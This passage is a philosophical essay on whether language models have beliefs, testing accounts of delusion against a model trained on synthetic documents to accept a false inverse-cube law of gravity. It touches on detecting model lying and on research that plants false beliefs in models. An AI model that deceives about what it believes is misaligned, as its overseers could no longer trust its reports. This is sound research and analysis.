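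The idea of separate agents would be absurd for a patient who called his wife an impostor on Monday and denied it on Tuesday, because he remembers Monday and we can ask him to explain himself. It is less absurd for a model that starts each conversation with no memory of the others. To show that the model is lying, we would need evidence of what it believes apart from what it says. Without that evidence, one could explain away any inconsistency as a lie, much as one could explain away any resistance to evidence as the effect of a mask.

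What counts as the believer also affects whether models meet Helton's requirement that a believer be able to revise the belief. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the information stored in them can't change in response to what a user says. But within a conversation, the model can take in new information and correct itself. Goldstein and Levinstein see no special reason to deny that this is a change of mind, since people also forget some of what they learn. On this view, the agent in one conversation could meet Helton's requirement, although the stored model could not.

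The believer might also be a character that the model plays. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the beliefs of language models depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Hamlet believes that his uncle is a murderer, but the actor who plays him doesn't. It would be harder to separate the character's beliefs from the actor's if the actor never left the role and made all his decisions in it. Likewise, if a model plays the same helpful assistant in almost every conversation, there may be little reason to distinguish the assistant's beliefs from the model's.

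Some systems that include a language model have more obvious candidates for beliefs. In Smallville, a simulated town that researchers built in 2023, each resident combines a language model with a written record of what has happened to it. One resident, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidates for this resident's beliefs are the sentences in its record. The believer would then be the whole system, including the record, and would last from one day to the next.

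### A model with a false law of gravity

The gravity model that Slocum and colleagues trained is a good case on which to compare the accounts, because it used its false law in physics problems but rejected it when asked to criticise a text. On this inverse cube law, doubling the distance between two objects reduces the pull to an eighth instead of a quarter. The main accounts of delusion would classify its state differently:

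| Account | Verdict on the model's state | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strict functionalism | Not a belief, because the model drops it in a relevant setting | Evidence that the request for criticism interfered |
| Modest doxasticism | Perhaps a belief, but one that the model endorses poorly | Whether the model defends the law when questioned |
| In-between belief | Partly a belief\*, and at most partly a belief if the model is not conscious | How the model behaves in many more settings |
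| Imagination, as role-play | Part of a pretence that ends when the user asks for criticism | Whether the model represents the law as false while using it |
| Acceptance | A premise that the model uses for certain purposes | Whether its use of the law depends on those purposes |
| Proper function | Probably not a belief, because the training did not aim at truth | Whether the law draws on states that earlier training had selected for truth |

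A strict functionalist could check for interference by giving the model a text that states the *correct* law and asking it to find the errors. If the model called that law false too, the request would seem to make it find fault with whatever it reads. Its criticism of the cube law would then be weak evidence of what it believes.

Bortolotti's minimal conditions are easier to meet, since the model draws conclusions from the law and the law affects what it does. For people, she also requires endorsement. A model that disowns the law as soon as someone asks it to criticise the law resembles the patients she calls borderline cases. If the model gave reasons for the law and kept to it under questioning, her standard would favour saying that the model believes it.

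Schwitzgebel would want to know more about how the model behaves across settings. The published rates help only a little, because Slocum and colleagues left out answers that did not clearly fit either the true claim or the false one. Some of those answers may be the in-between cases that interest Schwitzgebel most.

On the role-play reading, the model is pretending, and it stops when asked for criticism. Nobody told it to pretend, but it might have learned from the documents to act as if what they describe were true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a method that could help to test this by translating activations from a model's middle layers into words. When the original model processed answers that assumed a false claim, the translations tended to include words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared much less in translations from models that had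 learned the claim from documents.

If such words appeared while the gravity model was solving a physics problem, they would support the role-play reading. Their absence would be weaker evidence, since a reader absorbed in a novel does not keep thinking that the story is false. Currie's account has a second step, in which the patient mistakes his imagining for a belief. This step may be unnecessary for the model, because saying "I believe it" could be part of the role.

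Acceptance describes a model given a claim only in its instructions better than it describes the gravity model, because the instructed model usually attributes the claim to its instructions and often gives it up when challenged. To find out whether the gravity model is also following a policy, researchers could give it the same calculation for two people, a student whose textbook assumes the cube law and an engineer about to launch a satellite. If it used the cube law only for the student, it would be treating the law as a premise for some purposes, as a lawyer treats her client as innocent in court. Using the law for both would count in favour of belief.

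The proper function of the model's state is harder to determine. The researchers trained the model to predict documents that were false by design. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, this training would not by itself make truth the standard for the state. Nor is the state malfunctioning as a delusion does, because it is doing what the researchers wanted. But the model had already been further trained to answer questions. If that earlier training had selected some of its states for truth and the documents then changed those states, the cube law could be a false belief that the model acquired from bad evidence. The probes count slightly against this, since they could mostly distinguish blatant falsehoods like the cube law from claims the model had learned in the ordinary way.

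Several of these verdicts change if each conversation has its own believer. The agent that solves the physics problem may use the cube law for as long as it exists, while the one that criticises the text may never have believed it. But the first agent might also have dropped the law if someone had asked it for criticism. Researchers could test this by making both requests in the same conversation. If the model noticed the conflict and corrected its calculation, it would be doing what Ganapini requires of a believer. If it called the law false and then used it in the next calculation, it would be more like the patient who says the food is poisoned and eats it.
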